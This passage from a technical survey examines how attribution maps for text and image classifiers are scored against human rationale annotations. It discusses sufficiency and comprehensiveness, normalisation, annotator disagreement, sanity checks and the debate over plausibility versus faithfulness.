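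Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran this kind of test on a larger scale in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They used six text datasets and trained four kinds of model on each: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM; and RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model. They masked words by deleting them.

Their sufficiency score is 1 minus the fall in probability when only the marked words remain, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in ERASER. They count any rise in probability as a fall of zero, which keeps both sufficiency and comprehensiveness between 0 and 1.

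RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets, human marks had lower sufficiency for it than for logistic regression or the random forest. RoBERTa's comprehensiveness scores were higher, from 0.3 to 0.5. Incomplete marking did not always lead to low comprehensiveness. The full film reviews had the second-highest score for RoBERTa, although their annotators were not told to mark everything.

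Three examples show how differently a low score can arise:

- In one comment containing two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. Its sufficiency was 1.0, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other attack remained.
- For a claim about the release year of an album, the annotator marked the sentence with the date but not the album's title. Sufficiency was 0.005.
- For the sentences "A man sits on a couch" (shortened here) and "The man is laying down on the couch", the annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Sufficiency was 0.002 and comprehensiveness 0.999.

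Carton and colleagues attribute the first two results to the annotators and the third to the model, which had not learned that "sits" and "laying" contradict each other. Another possible reason for the third result is that the model was trained on whole sentences, not on pairs of bare words.

### Correcting for an empty input

Weak models can score well on sufficiency simply because their predictions hardly change. If a model gives a label a probability of 0.60 with the full text and 0.50 with no text, removing words will usually lower the probability by 0.10 at most, and sufficiency will be at least 0.90. Carton and colleagues therefore divide by the difference between the full text and an empty input. When no probability needs clipping, their formulas reduce to

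normalised sufficiency = (p(marked) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(full) − p(rest)) / (p(full) − p(empty)),

where "rest" is the text without the marked words. The table compares two invented models.

| Model | Full text | Marked words | Empty input | Sufficiency | Normalised sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
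| Strong | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

In the real data, this correction removed the apparent advantage of the weaker models. The main exception was logistic regression on film snippets, which often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, so the denominator was small and both normalised scores stayed very high. When the denominator is close to zero, a tiny change in probability can move the normalised score from 0 to 1, so papers should report the denominator too.

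In FEVER, removing the marked evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. Most of this gap disappeared once Carton and colleagues corrected for the model's default prediction, but a similar gap remained in the film reviews and in MultiRC.

Even for a single model, the scores depended on when training stopped. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating. Small differences in these scores between two models may therefore mean little.

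### When the evidence is an absence

One of the six datasets, WikiAttack, consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, and the task is to detect personal attacks. The annotators marked every attack they found, so on average they marked 35% of the words in comments with an attack and less than 5% in comments without one.

The annotation for the comment "makes sense . have a good one ." is empty. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty input, so sufficiency is 0.971, which looks excellent. Comprehensiveness is 0 because there are no annotated words to remove. After normalisation, both scores are 0.

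A score of 0 is a more accurate measure than 0.971 of how much information the marked words give the model. The comment got its label because it contains no attack, and no selection of its words can express that, so the low score isn't evidence that the annotator did a poor job. GTC has the same problem, since it is undefined for an empty annotation. It makes more sense to score only the comments with attacks and to test the others differently, for example by inserting an attack and checking whether the prediction changes.

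### Accuracy on the marked words

A fall in probability doesn't necessarily mean a model is less accurate, so Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy in three set-ups. In the first, they trained and tested it on full texts. In the second, they trained it on full texts and tested it on the marked words alone. In the third, they trained and tested it on the marked words alone.

On four of the six datasets, at least one set-up with marked words beat the full texts. MultiRC and the film snippets had almost the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but testing on the marked words alone raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on the snippets. Also training on the marked words helped on four datasets, substantially on e-SNLI.

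The e-SNLI result may be partly due to the annotation rules. DeYoung and colleagues explain that annotators had to mark at least one word of the first sentence if the second followed from it or contradicted it. Otherwise, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A model trained on the marked words could therefore learn that an empty first sentence means "neutral", without understanding either sentence. In WikiAttack, an empty text similarly usually means "no attack", but accuracy did not improve, perhaps because 1,049 annotated comments were too few for the model to benefit.

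### Redundant and irrelevant words

An annotation can score well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness and still contain many useless words. The extreme case is an annotation of the whole text. To detect this, Carton and colleagues removed random words from the annotation in steps of 5% and recalculated both normalised scores at each step. They call the results fidelity curves.

| What the marked words are like | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
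|---|---|---|
| Brief: nearly every word matters | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant: several words are each enough | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Dependent: the words work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |
| Irrelevant: many words don't matter | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |

Suppose "excellent" and "wonderful" are each enough for a positive prediction, and an annotator has marked both. If we remove "wonderful" from the annotation, sufficiency stays high because "excellent" is still enough. But comprehensiveness falls sharply, because "wonderful" is now an unmarked word that can support the prediction by itself. If a model instead needs "smells" and "rich" together, removing "rich" from the annotation makes sufficiency fall sharply. Comprehensiveness stays high, because the unmarked "rich" can't support the prediction without "smells".

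The film reviews, film snippets and personal attacks showed the redundant pattern. MultiRC and e-SNLI showed the dependent pattern. This makes sense for MultiRC, where each question needs information from two to four sentences. In FEVER, both scores fell fast. Carton and colleagues call this irrelevance, but it fits their definition of brevity. They describe the curves only as relatively fast or slow, without a numerical cut-off. Six datasets are also too few to show whether the type of task causes the differences.

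A low GTC is weak evidence against a map when the marked words are redundant, because the map can miss most of them and still identify enough for the decision. If the words are dependent, a map that misses half of them has probably missed something the model needs.

### Scoring against several annotators

When annotators disagree, researchers usually merge their marks by majority vote. In two hate speech datasets that Muscato and colleagues worked with, the words that different annotators marked had an average IoU of 0.35 for English and 0.67 for Portuguese.

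One English post shows how merging the annotators' marks affects the scores. Three annotators marked six, eight and five words. The one who marked eight called the post offensive, and the other two called it hate speech. A model trained on majority votes highlighted six words, and a model trained on graded marks, which keep the differences between annotators, highlighted nine. The table gives the F1 of each selection against several possible standards, calculated from the words that Muscato and colleagues list.

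| Standard | Six-word selection | Nine-word selection |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second annotator | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Third annotator | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Average over the three | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Any word marked by anyone | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The majority vote is identical to the first annotator's marks. It leaves out three words that only the second annotator chose, so a map loses points for highlighting them. Unlike a single merged score, separate scores against each annotator show whose marks a map matches.

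Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer standards generally give better results, but the results differed between the two datasets. With one of their training methods, the best graded version scored higher than the majority-vote version on the English posts (token F1 of 0.681 against 0.651) but lower on the Portuguese ones (0.655 against 0.745). Keeping disagreement may help less where annotators agree more. The training data changed along with the standard, and each result comes from a single random seed, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of merging annotations.

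### Whose evidence

Disagreement may also reflect differences between demographic groups. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) had 744 people annotate film-review snippets, other short texts expressing opinions, and common-sense questions. They balanced the annotators across two age groups and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and white), and one person from each of the six combinations annotated each text. Annotators chose their own label before marking the evidence for it, because people are often wrong about the reasons for someone else's choice.

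Across 16 language models, the attribution maps generally agreed best with older annotators, white annotators or both. Agreement with people correlated negatively with model size. If researchers had recruited mostly older white annotators, the same maps would have looked more plausible. However, the groups are less clear-cut than they appear in the study design, because many people recruited as Latino described themselves as white in the survey. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues replaced participants whose answers didn't match.

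Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied the groups that hate speech targets rather than the groups annotators belong to. With integrated gradients on BERT, another pretrained language model, the average AUPRC was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. They report a gap of 0.08 between the best and worst groups, but these two figures differ by 0.11.

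The gap may have causes other than worse maps for posts about refugees. The AUPRC of random scores rises with the share of words that annotators mark, and that share may differ between groups. Annotators may also agree less on posts about some groups, and Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous annotations can lower the scores. A fair comparison would require a random baseline and a measure of human agreement for each group.

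### Choices for a new annotation

The instructions should say whether annotators should mark all the evidence or only enough to support the label, and define evidence by a test they can apply. Asking whether removing a word would lower their confidence worked best on the film snippets. Annotators also need to be able to mark nothing when the reason for a label is the absence of something, so researchers can't use empty submissions to detect careless workers and should use a short trial round instead. Researchers should publish the exact wording of the instructions, how they selected annotators and each annotator's separate marks along with the data.

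A meaningful majority vote needs at least three annotators. Marking every document several times takes a long time, since a medical professional needed about 31 minutes for one clinical-trial article in DeYoung and colleagues' project. However, a sample of documents is enough to estimate agreement. If agreement varies between documents as much as it did in FEVER, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 0.02.

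The same sample provides a human ceiling, the score people get when compared with one another using the measure applied to the maps. DeYoung and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. They trained a two-stage model on human marks to select evidence and then predict the label from it.

| Dataset | Token F1, model | Token F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| e-SNLI | 0.70 | 0.80 |
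| CoS-E | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.62 |

The 0.52 on CoS-E is about four fifths of the human figure, while the 0.13 on BoolQ is far below what people achieve. For a fair comparison, each annotator should be scored only against the others, and the map against the same individual annotators. A map can score higher than the annotators do. In the hate speech post, the three annotators have an average F1 of 0.75 with one another, and the six-word selection reaches 0.87 because it matches the majority, which is closer to each annotator than they are to one another.

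## Deciding what a high or low score means

An overlap score compares a map with an annotation, and the model affects the score only through the map. A low score can mean that the model uses other evidence, but it can also come from a misleading map, an incomplete annotation or an unsuitable threshold. A high score can come from a map that would look much the same if the model were untrained.

### Causes and checks

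| Score | Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unsuitable threshold | Recalculate the score at several thresholds | At some of them it is well above a control map's score |
| Low | Map too coarse for the object | Count the cells of the map that the object covers, then compute a finer map | The object covers only a few cells, and the finer map scores higher |
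| Low | Incomplete annotation | Ask new people to mark all the evidence, without showing them the map | Their marks include much of the salient set |
| Low | Map misreports the model | Mask the salient set, then keep only that set, and do the same with random sets of equal size | The salient set matters no more than the random sets |
| Low | Model uses other evidence | The same masking tests | The salient set matters far more than the random sets, and people don't accept it as evidence |
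| High | Map doesn't depend on what the model learned | Randomise the model's weights and recompute the map | The map hardly changes |
| High | Map highlights the expected features, but the model uses others | The same masking tests | The salient set matters no more than the random sets |
| High | Model uses the marked region for the wrong reason | Change one property of the region, such as its colour or a general word of praise | The prediction follows that property |

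The threshold and the resolution are worth checking first because they take little effort to check. Several causes can apply at once, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

Masking can't distinguish an incomplete annotation from a shortcut, because the model uses unmarked features in both cases. The difference is whether people accept those features as evidence. For example, they would accept a second phrase calling a film dull as evidence that a review is negative, but they wouldn't accept the snow behind a wolf as evidence that the animal is a wolf.

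The random sets matter because removing almost anything can lower a model's confidence. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared raw comprehensiveness scores with random removal results, using reasoning steps written by large language models. The two disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score looked good although the selected parts did not clearly beat random ones.

### Low scores on brain scans

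*SVD-Fusion CAM* includes two groups of images that score low for what seem to be different reasons. The study trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans, with an accuracy of 97.9%, and compared its maps with outlines of the tumours. The coarse map had 8 by 8 cells, and a second version added a 30 by 30 layer. Lift is the share of attribution inside the outline divided by the share of the image that the outline covers, so a uniform map has a lift of 1.

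| Tumour | Share of image | Cells covered, coarse map | Lift, coarse map | Peak inside, coarse map | Peak inside, finer layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 4.7% | 3.0 | 4.16 | 53.4% | 75.1% |
| Glioma | 3.9% | 2.5 | 1.71 | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Pituitary | 1.4% | 0.9 | 1.63 | 7.3% | 27.7% |

An average pituitary tumour is smaller than one cell of the coarse map, so the map cannot show where in that cell the evidence lies. Adding the finer layer made the peak almost four times as likely to fall inside the tumour, so the low score was partly due to coarse resolution. The paper estimates that an object should cover at least about four cells. On ordinary photographs, the finer layer stopped increasing the amount of attribution inside the box once objects reached roughly that size.

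Gliomas are nearly as large as meningiomas but have less than half the lift, so resolution doesn't explain the difference. Meningiomas have sharp borders, while gliomas spread into surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the outline. The paper suggests the classifier may use this swelling, in which case a faithful map would score low.

That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The maps could also be less accurate for gliomas, or the outlines could be less reliable because the borders are hard to see. The study ran deletion and insertion tests but reports them for all tumour types together. A direct test would mask the swelling, leave the tumour visible, and compare the result with masking equally large areas elsewhere in the brain.

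### Whether agreement predicts faithfulness

Researchers could skip many of these checks if maps that agree with people were usually more faithful. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement and faithfulness for several attribution methods applied to the same classifiers. In the table, AUPRC measures agreement and comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random |
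|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

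LIME has the higher comprehensiveness score on all seven datasets, but attention has the higher AUPRC on five of them, including the film reviews. On the other two, e-SNLI and FEVER, LIME is higher on both measures. The classifier's performance doesn't explain why the measures disagree on some datasets and not others, since its F1 was 0.97 on the film reviews and 0.96 on e-SNLI.

Attention looks worse when compared with the random columns. On every dataset except the film reviews, removing the words with the most attention lowered the probability by at most 0.024 more than removing random words. The most extreme case is the clinical-trial articles, where attention's AUPRC was 36 times the chance level but removing its top words had no effect. The classifier was poor, with an F1 of 0.43, and removing random words hardly changed its probability either. But removing the words with the largest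 gradients lowered it by 0.046, so the classifier was using some words that attention had ranked too low.

#### Individual texts

These averages compare attribution methods, but a researcher may also want to know which of a single method's maps to trust. Basu and Chakraborty examined this with GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, using about 400 e-SNLI examples for each model. They kept only the top 20% of the words in each map and measured how much of the prediction was preserved, then did the same with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the prediction than the map's words did.

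The correlation between the win rate and the map's IoU with the human marks was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models. A sample of 400 examples is large enough to reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so a weak relationship may exist, but a high IoU was no practical help in picking out the more faithful maps. This is consistent with LIME's win on both agreement and faithfulness on the same dataset, because one method can beat another on average even if IoU doesn't predict which of its own maps are faithful. The win rate also covers only one of the two masking tests, the one that keeps the highlighted words.

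When the other words were deleted, the highlighted words had a win rate below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of seven language models, four English datasets and two attribution methods. Half of those 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is close to chance. The lowest was 29.5%, for the gradient method with GPT-2 on e-SNLI. Basu and Chakraborty found that gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

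#### Models trained on human marks

Agreement and faithfulness can rise together when training pushes a model towards the words people marked. Muscato and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers this way. In their results table, token F1 and comprehensiveness have a correlation of 0.87 across the nine Portuguese classifiers and 0.43 across the ten English ones. The table includes only the best configurations, and comparing different models is risky because a more confident model's probability can fall further. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a model that learns to rely on the marked words should also change its prediction more when they are removed.

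Training on human marks doesn't always have this effect. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight classifiers to detect biased sentences in news articles. They used two sizes each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and trained each with and without experts' marks on the words responsible for the bias. The experts had marked fewer than two words per biased sentence on average. The researchers measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so chance is 0.5.

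The best attribution method tested, which multiplies attention by its gradient, had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.69. Training on the annotators' marks was meant to raise agreement so that the effects of agreement could be studied, but it lowered AUROC for three of the four models.

Chen and colleagues then searched each classifier for a circuit, a small group of components that produces the prediction. They masked the words the experts had marked, restored the original activity of up to 30 attention heads (the units that pass information between words), and measured how much of the gap between biased and unbiased sentences returned. The ordinary RoBERTa-base had the highest AUROC, 0.69, but almost none of its gap returned. Several BERT models had lower agreement with the experts but more recoverable circuits.

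The eight classifiers showed no consistent relationship between the two measures, though eight is too few to rule one out. A poorly recoverable circuit is also weak evidence against a map, because the classifier may use exactly the words the map highlights but spread the computation over more than 30 heads. Masking the highlighted words would test the map more directly.

Even a good attribution method may have to give up some agreement with people to gain faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared three types of highlighted explanation. The type that marks interactions between spans of words did best on most properties, but it showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people.

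### Tests with a known answer

Masking gives indirect evidence of what a model uses. Researchers can get more direct evidence by building a task in which only certain features can determine the label, then checking that the model has learned the intended rule.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, generated images of 64 by 64 pixels with white objects on a black background. Each image contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both, which makes 12 types of image.

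They labelled the images by seven rules and trained a network on each set of labels. Two rules were simple and depended on one object, for example whether the large box was present. The other five were complex. Under one of them, an image with both boxes gets the label 1 and an image with only the large box gets 0. If there is no large box, the letter determines the label. The networks were almost perfectly accurate on new images of every type. Because some types differ in only one object, this accuracy shows which objects affect the prediction.

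Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. The results depended heavily on the rule:

- With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Plain gradients and three related methods did not. All methods did worse when the image contained more irrelevant objects.
- With complex rules, every method did worse. Integrated gradients only just reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM fell further.
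- Out of all the methods and complex rules, only one combination succeeded on every type of image.

Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object in the image, whichever rule the network had learned. A user who didn't know the rule could not have worked it out from the maps. Two deeper networks gave similar results, and using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the scores worse.

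The correct map is debatable for images that contain only the large box. Their label is 0 partly because the small box is missing, and no map can highlight a missing box. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant in these images. This ambiguity doesn't explain the poor results, because the methods also failed on images with both boxes, where nothing relevant was missing.

#### Testing the faithfulness measures

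Known answers can also show which faithfulness measures are reliable. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), each image contains one of six geometric shapes on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape has the same mix of backgrounds, so the background cannot help a network tell the shapes apart. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues treated the shape's pixels as the right answer and measured how closely the maps from ten attribution methods matched them. They checked which faithfulness measures gave the best scores to the most accurate maps.

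Average Drop, a widely used measure, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and records how far the class probability falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, even a map that was 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well as real maps, because it only darkened the image.

ROAD, which compares removing the most important pixels with removing the least important ones, gave low scores to these trivial maps. Domeniconi and colleagues combined it with measures of compactness and stability in a new score, ARCC, which tracked accuracy best on the geometric shapes. On a second synthetic dataset, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well.

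The known answer is less certain here than in the experiment with boxes. The backgrounds carry no information about the label, but a network may need only part of a shape, such as one corner of a triangle. Domeniconi and colleagues compare maps by cosine similarity. A map that marks a quarter of the shape's pixels, all equally, has a similarity of only 0.5 with the whole shape, even if those are the only pixels the network uses.

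#### Planted evidence in text

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied a related idea to 40 short written medical cases with planted signs of urgency, some with distracting sentences, and to 60 e-SNLI examples with human highlights. In a case about a stroke, removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01, because the model was already almost certain. Ranking words by these changes put filler and distracting words near the top. Methods that removed words in many combinations ranked the three main signs of stroke first. Explaining a text with 512 combinations and then testing the result with full deletion and insertion curves took more than 1,000 model runs.

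Planted signs are a weaker standard than a rule the network had to learn. They are the right evidence for the label, but a model can reach the right answer from something else in the text, so a map that misses them may still be faithful.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that needs no annotation or special images. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards, and compares the new maps with the originals. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. If a map stays the same when the weights change, it can't show what the network learned.

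*SVD-Fusion CAM* ran this test on 60 brain-scan images with five sets of random weights. The table shows how often each map's peak fell inside the tumour, and how strongly the map correlated with the original after only the final classification layer was randomised.

| Method | Peak inside tumour | Correlation after randomising |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 43.3% | 0.28 |
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 0.92 |
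| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.6% | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.33 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12.2% | 1.00 |

LayerCAM had the best score of the existing methods, yet its map hardly changed when the network could no longer classify anything. Its overlap with the tumours is therefore weak evidence about how the network classifies them. Eigen-CAM's map could not have changed, because it depends only on activity before the final layer.

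The paper compares both methods to edge detectors, which goes a little too far for LayerCAM. LayerCAM's correlation fell to about 0.55 when the study randomised deeper layers too, so its map depends partly on what those layers learned. The study also applied LayerCAM to the deepest layer, although the method is designed to use shallower ones.

Passing the test doesn't show that a map is right. Kim and colleagues report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM were among the few methods that passed the original version, but in their own experiment plain gradients failed even with simple rules. Differences between methods that pass are also hard to interpret. After the study randomised most of the network, the correlations for most methods were around 0.3 and varied too much between runs to rank the methods reliably.

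Failing a sanity check can be misleading too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each. On these pictures, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, passed as well as the plain gradient did. Overlap scores have the same problem with single-object pictures, because a map has little else to highlight.

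### The dispute over plausibility

Researchers disagree about whether agreement with human annotations should count in favour of an explanation. The practical reason to count it is that people use maps to judge whether a prediction is right. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested this with networks that answer questions about pictures. It counted maps as helpful if they highlighted relevant regions more when the network was right than when it was wrong. This measure correlated strongly with how well users predicted whether the network's answer was correct.

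However, this doesn't justify preferring high overlap on every input. If a method's maps matched human expectations equally well for right and wrong answers, its helpfulness would be zero. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, describes three studies in which maps failed to help people deal with the model's errors, presumably because the maps looked almost identical whether the model was right or wrong. Tuning a method to match people on every input would make this problem worse.

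When the task was about the model itself, such as predicting its answers, most studies in that review found maps more useful when the model was wrong, and often useless or harmful when it was right. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) offers an explanation. People tend to assume that a model will give the answer they would, and seeing a map reminds them that it may not. This improves their guesses when the model is wrong and worsens them when it is right. If so, part of the benefit comes from general doubt about the model, which even an unfaithful map might raise.

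Other user studies suggest that people don't pay close attention to the quality of a map. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), obviously faulty maps did not significantly reduce trust in the model's predictions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a study in which users looked for four kinds of bug. Users relied on the prediction rather than the map for every kind except spurious correlations, which is encouraging for anyone who uses maps to look for shortcuts.

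The main argument against plausibility is that a map can score well by hiding a model's errors. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that agreement measures compare a map with prior knowledge unrelated to the model. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a network that detects tumours in X-rays by a small cross printed at the bottom of every positive image. A faithful map would highlight the cross, and a user would think the map was bad. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) adds that evaluation criteria determine which explanation methods are accepted. If researchers selected methods by agreement, they would reject the one that revealed the cross.

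Jacovi and Goldberg answer the practical argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Better decisions therefore show that the maps are useful but don't establish that they are faithful.

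*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends keeping plausibility, but accepting several valid human explanations for subjective tasks and considering whether the judge is an expert or a layperson. These changes would make agreement scores fairer to good maps that differ from one person's marks. They would not help with the X-ray, because no reasonable annotator would mark the cross.

The critics have the stronger case when overlap is used to choose an attribution method, because if a model relies on a shortcut, a method that hides the shortcut scores higher than one that reveals it. Overlap is much easier to defend as a way to find predictions to inspect, because a low score then only prompts further checks.

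### Diagnosing a photograph

The snowmobile photograph from the first section has a low overlap score because LIME's top five patches highlight a helmet outside the annotated box. The follow-up results here are invented to illustrate a possible diagnosis.

The score stays low when the threshold is changed to keep ten patches instead of five, because the extra patches add more of the rider but very little of the snowmobile. Resolution doesn't explain the low score either, since the snowmobile is large and covers many patches. When new annotators are asked to mark everything that shows it is a snowmobile, they mark the machine and its tracks, and none marks the helmet.

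That leaves the map and the model as possible explanations. LIME built its map by greying out patches, so masking the helmet with grey would partly repeat the same measurements. Blurring it would be a more independent test.

| Input | Probability of "snowmobile" |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.90 |
| Helmet masked | 0.35 |
| Random areas of the same size masked | 0.87 |
| Only the helmet visible | 0.62 |
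| Only random areas of the same size visible | 0.03 |
| Snowmobile masked | 0.80 |

The helmet matters far more than random areas in both tests, so the map is right about its importance. The model also remains fairly confident when the snowmobile is missing. The overlap score is therefore low because the model relies mainly on the helmet in this photograph. If masking the helmet had made no difference and masking the snowmobile had lowered the probability to 0.20, the map would have been wrong.

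One photograph can't show that the network does this regularly. To find out, someone could test it on pictures of snowmobiles without riders and of people in helmets without snowmobiles. If the network misses many of the snowmobiles and labels many of the people "snowmobile", it has learned a shortcut.

### Diagnosing a review

The beer review can show how a high score misleads. Suppose an attention map for a network that predicts aroma ratings highlights "Excellent", "aroma", "dark" and "fruit". All four words are in the 17-word aroma sentence, so SC is 1. Four words chosen at random from the 64-word review would all fall in that sentence only about once in 267 tries. The results in the table are also invented.

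| Input | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.91 |
| Four highlighted words masked | 0.90 |
| Only the four highlighted words kept | 0.63 |
| Only four random words kept | 0.64 |
| Every word masked | 0.60 |
| "nice" in the last sentence masked | 0.70 |
| "nice" and the four highlighted words masked | 0.69 |

Masking the four highlighted words has almost no effect, but another word could be making up for the loss. Keeping only those four words is more informative, because the model then does no better than it does with random words. The four could still matter in combination with other words, so the next step is to mask each word in turn, which takes 64 runs. Masking "nice" causes the largest drop. Once "nice" is masked, also masking the four highlighted words makes almost no further difference, so they were not acting as a backup for it.

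Words in a review can also be replaced with their opposites, which is hard to do with parts of a photograph. Changing "Excellent aroma" to "Faint aroma" leaves a natural sentence, with no gaps or mask tokens. If the prediction stays at 0.90, the network is not using what the reviewer wrote about the smell. If changing "nice" to "poor" then lowers the prediction to 0.66, the network is predicting aroma from general praise, even though the map, like the annotation, highlighted the words about smell.

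If the edits and the masking tests disagree, the replacement for the masked words may be the cause. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention maps for the language model Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. The highlighted words beat 86.4% of random sets when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when the other words were replaced with words from other texts. For Qwen 2.5, the two figures were 77.3% and 77.5%, so the choice of replacement would not change a conclusion about that model.
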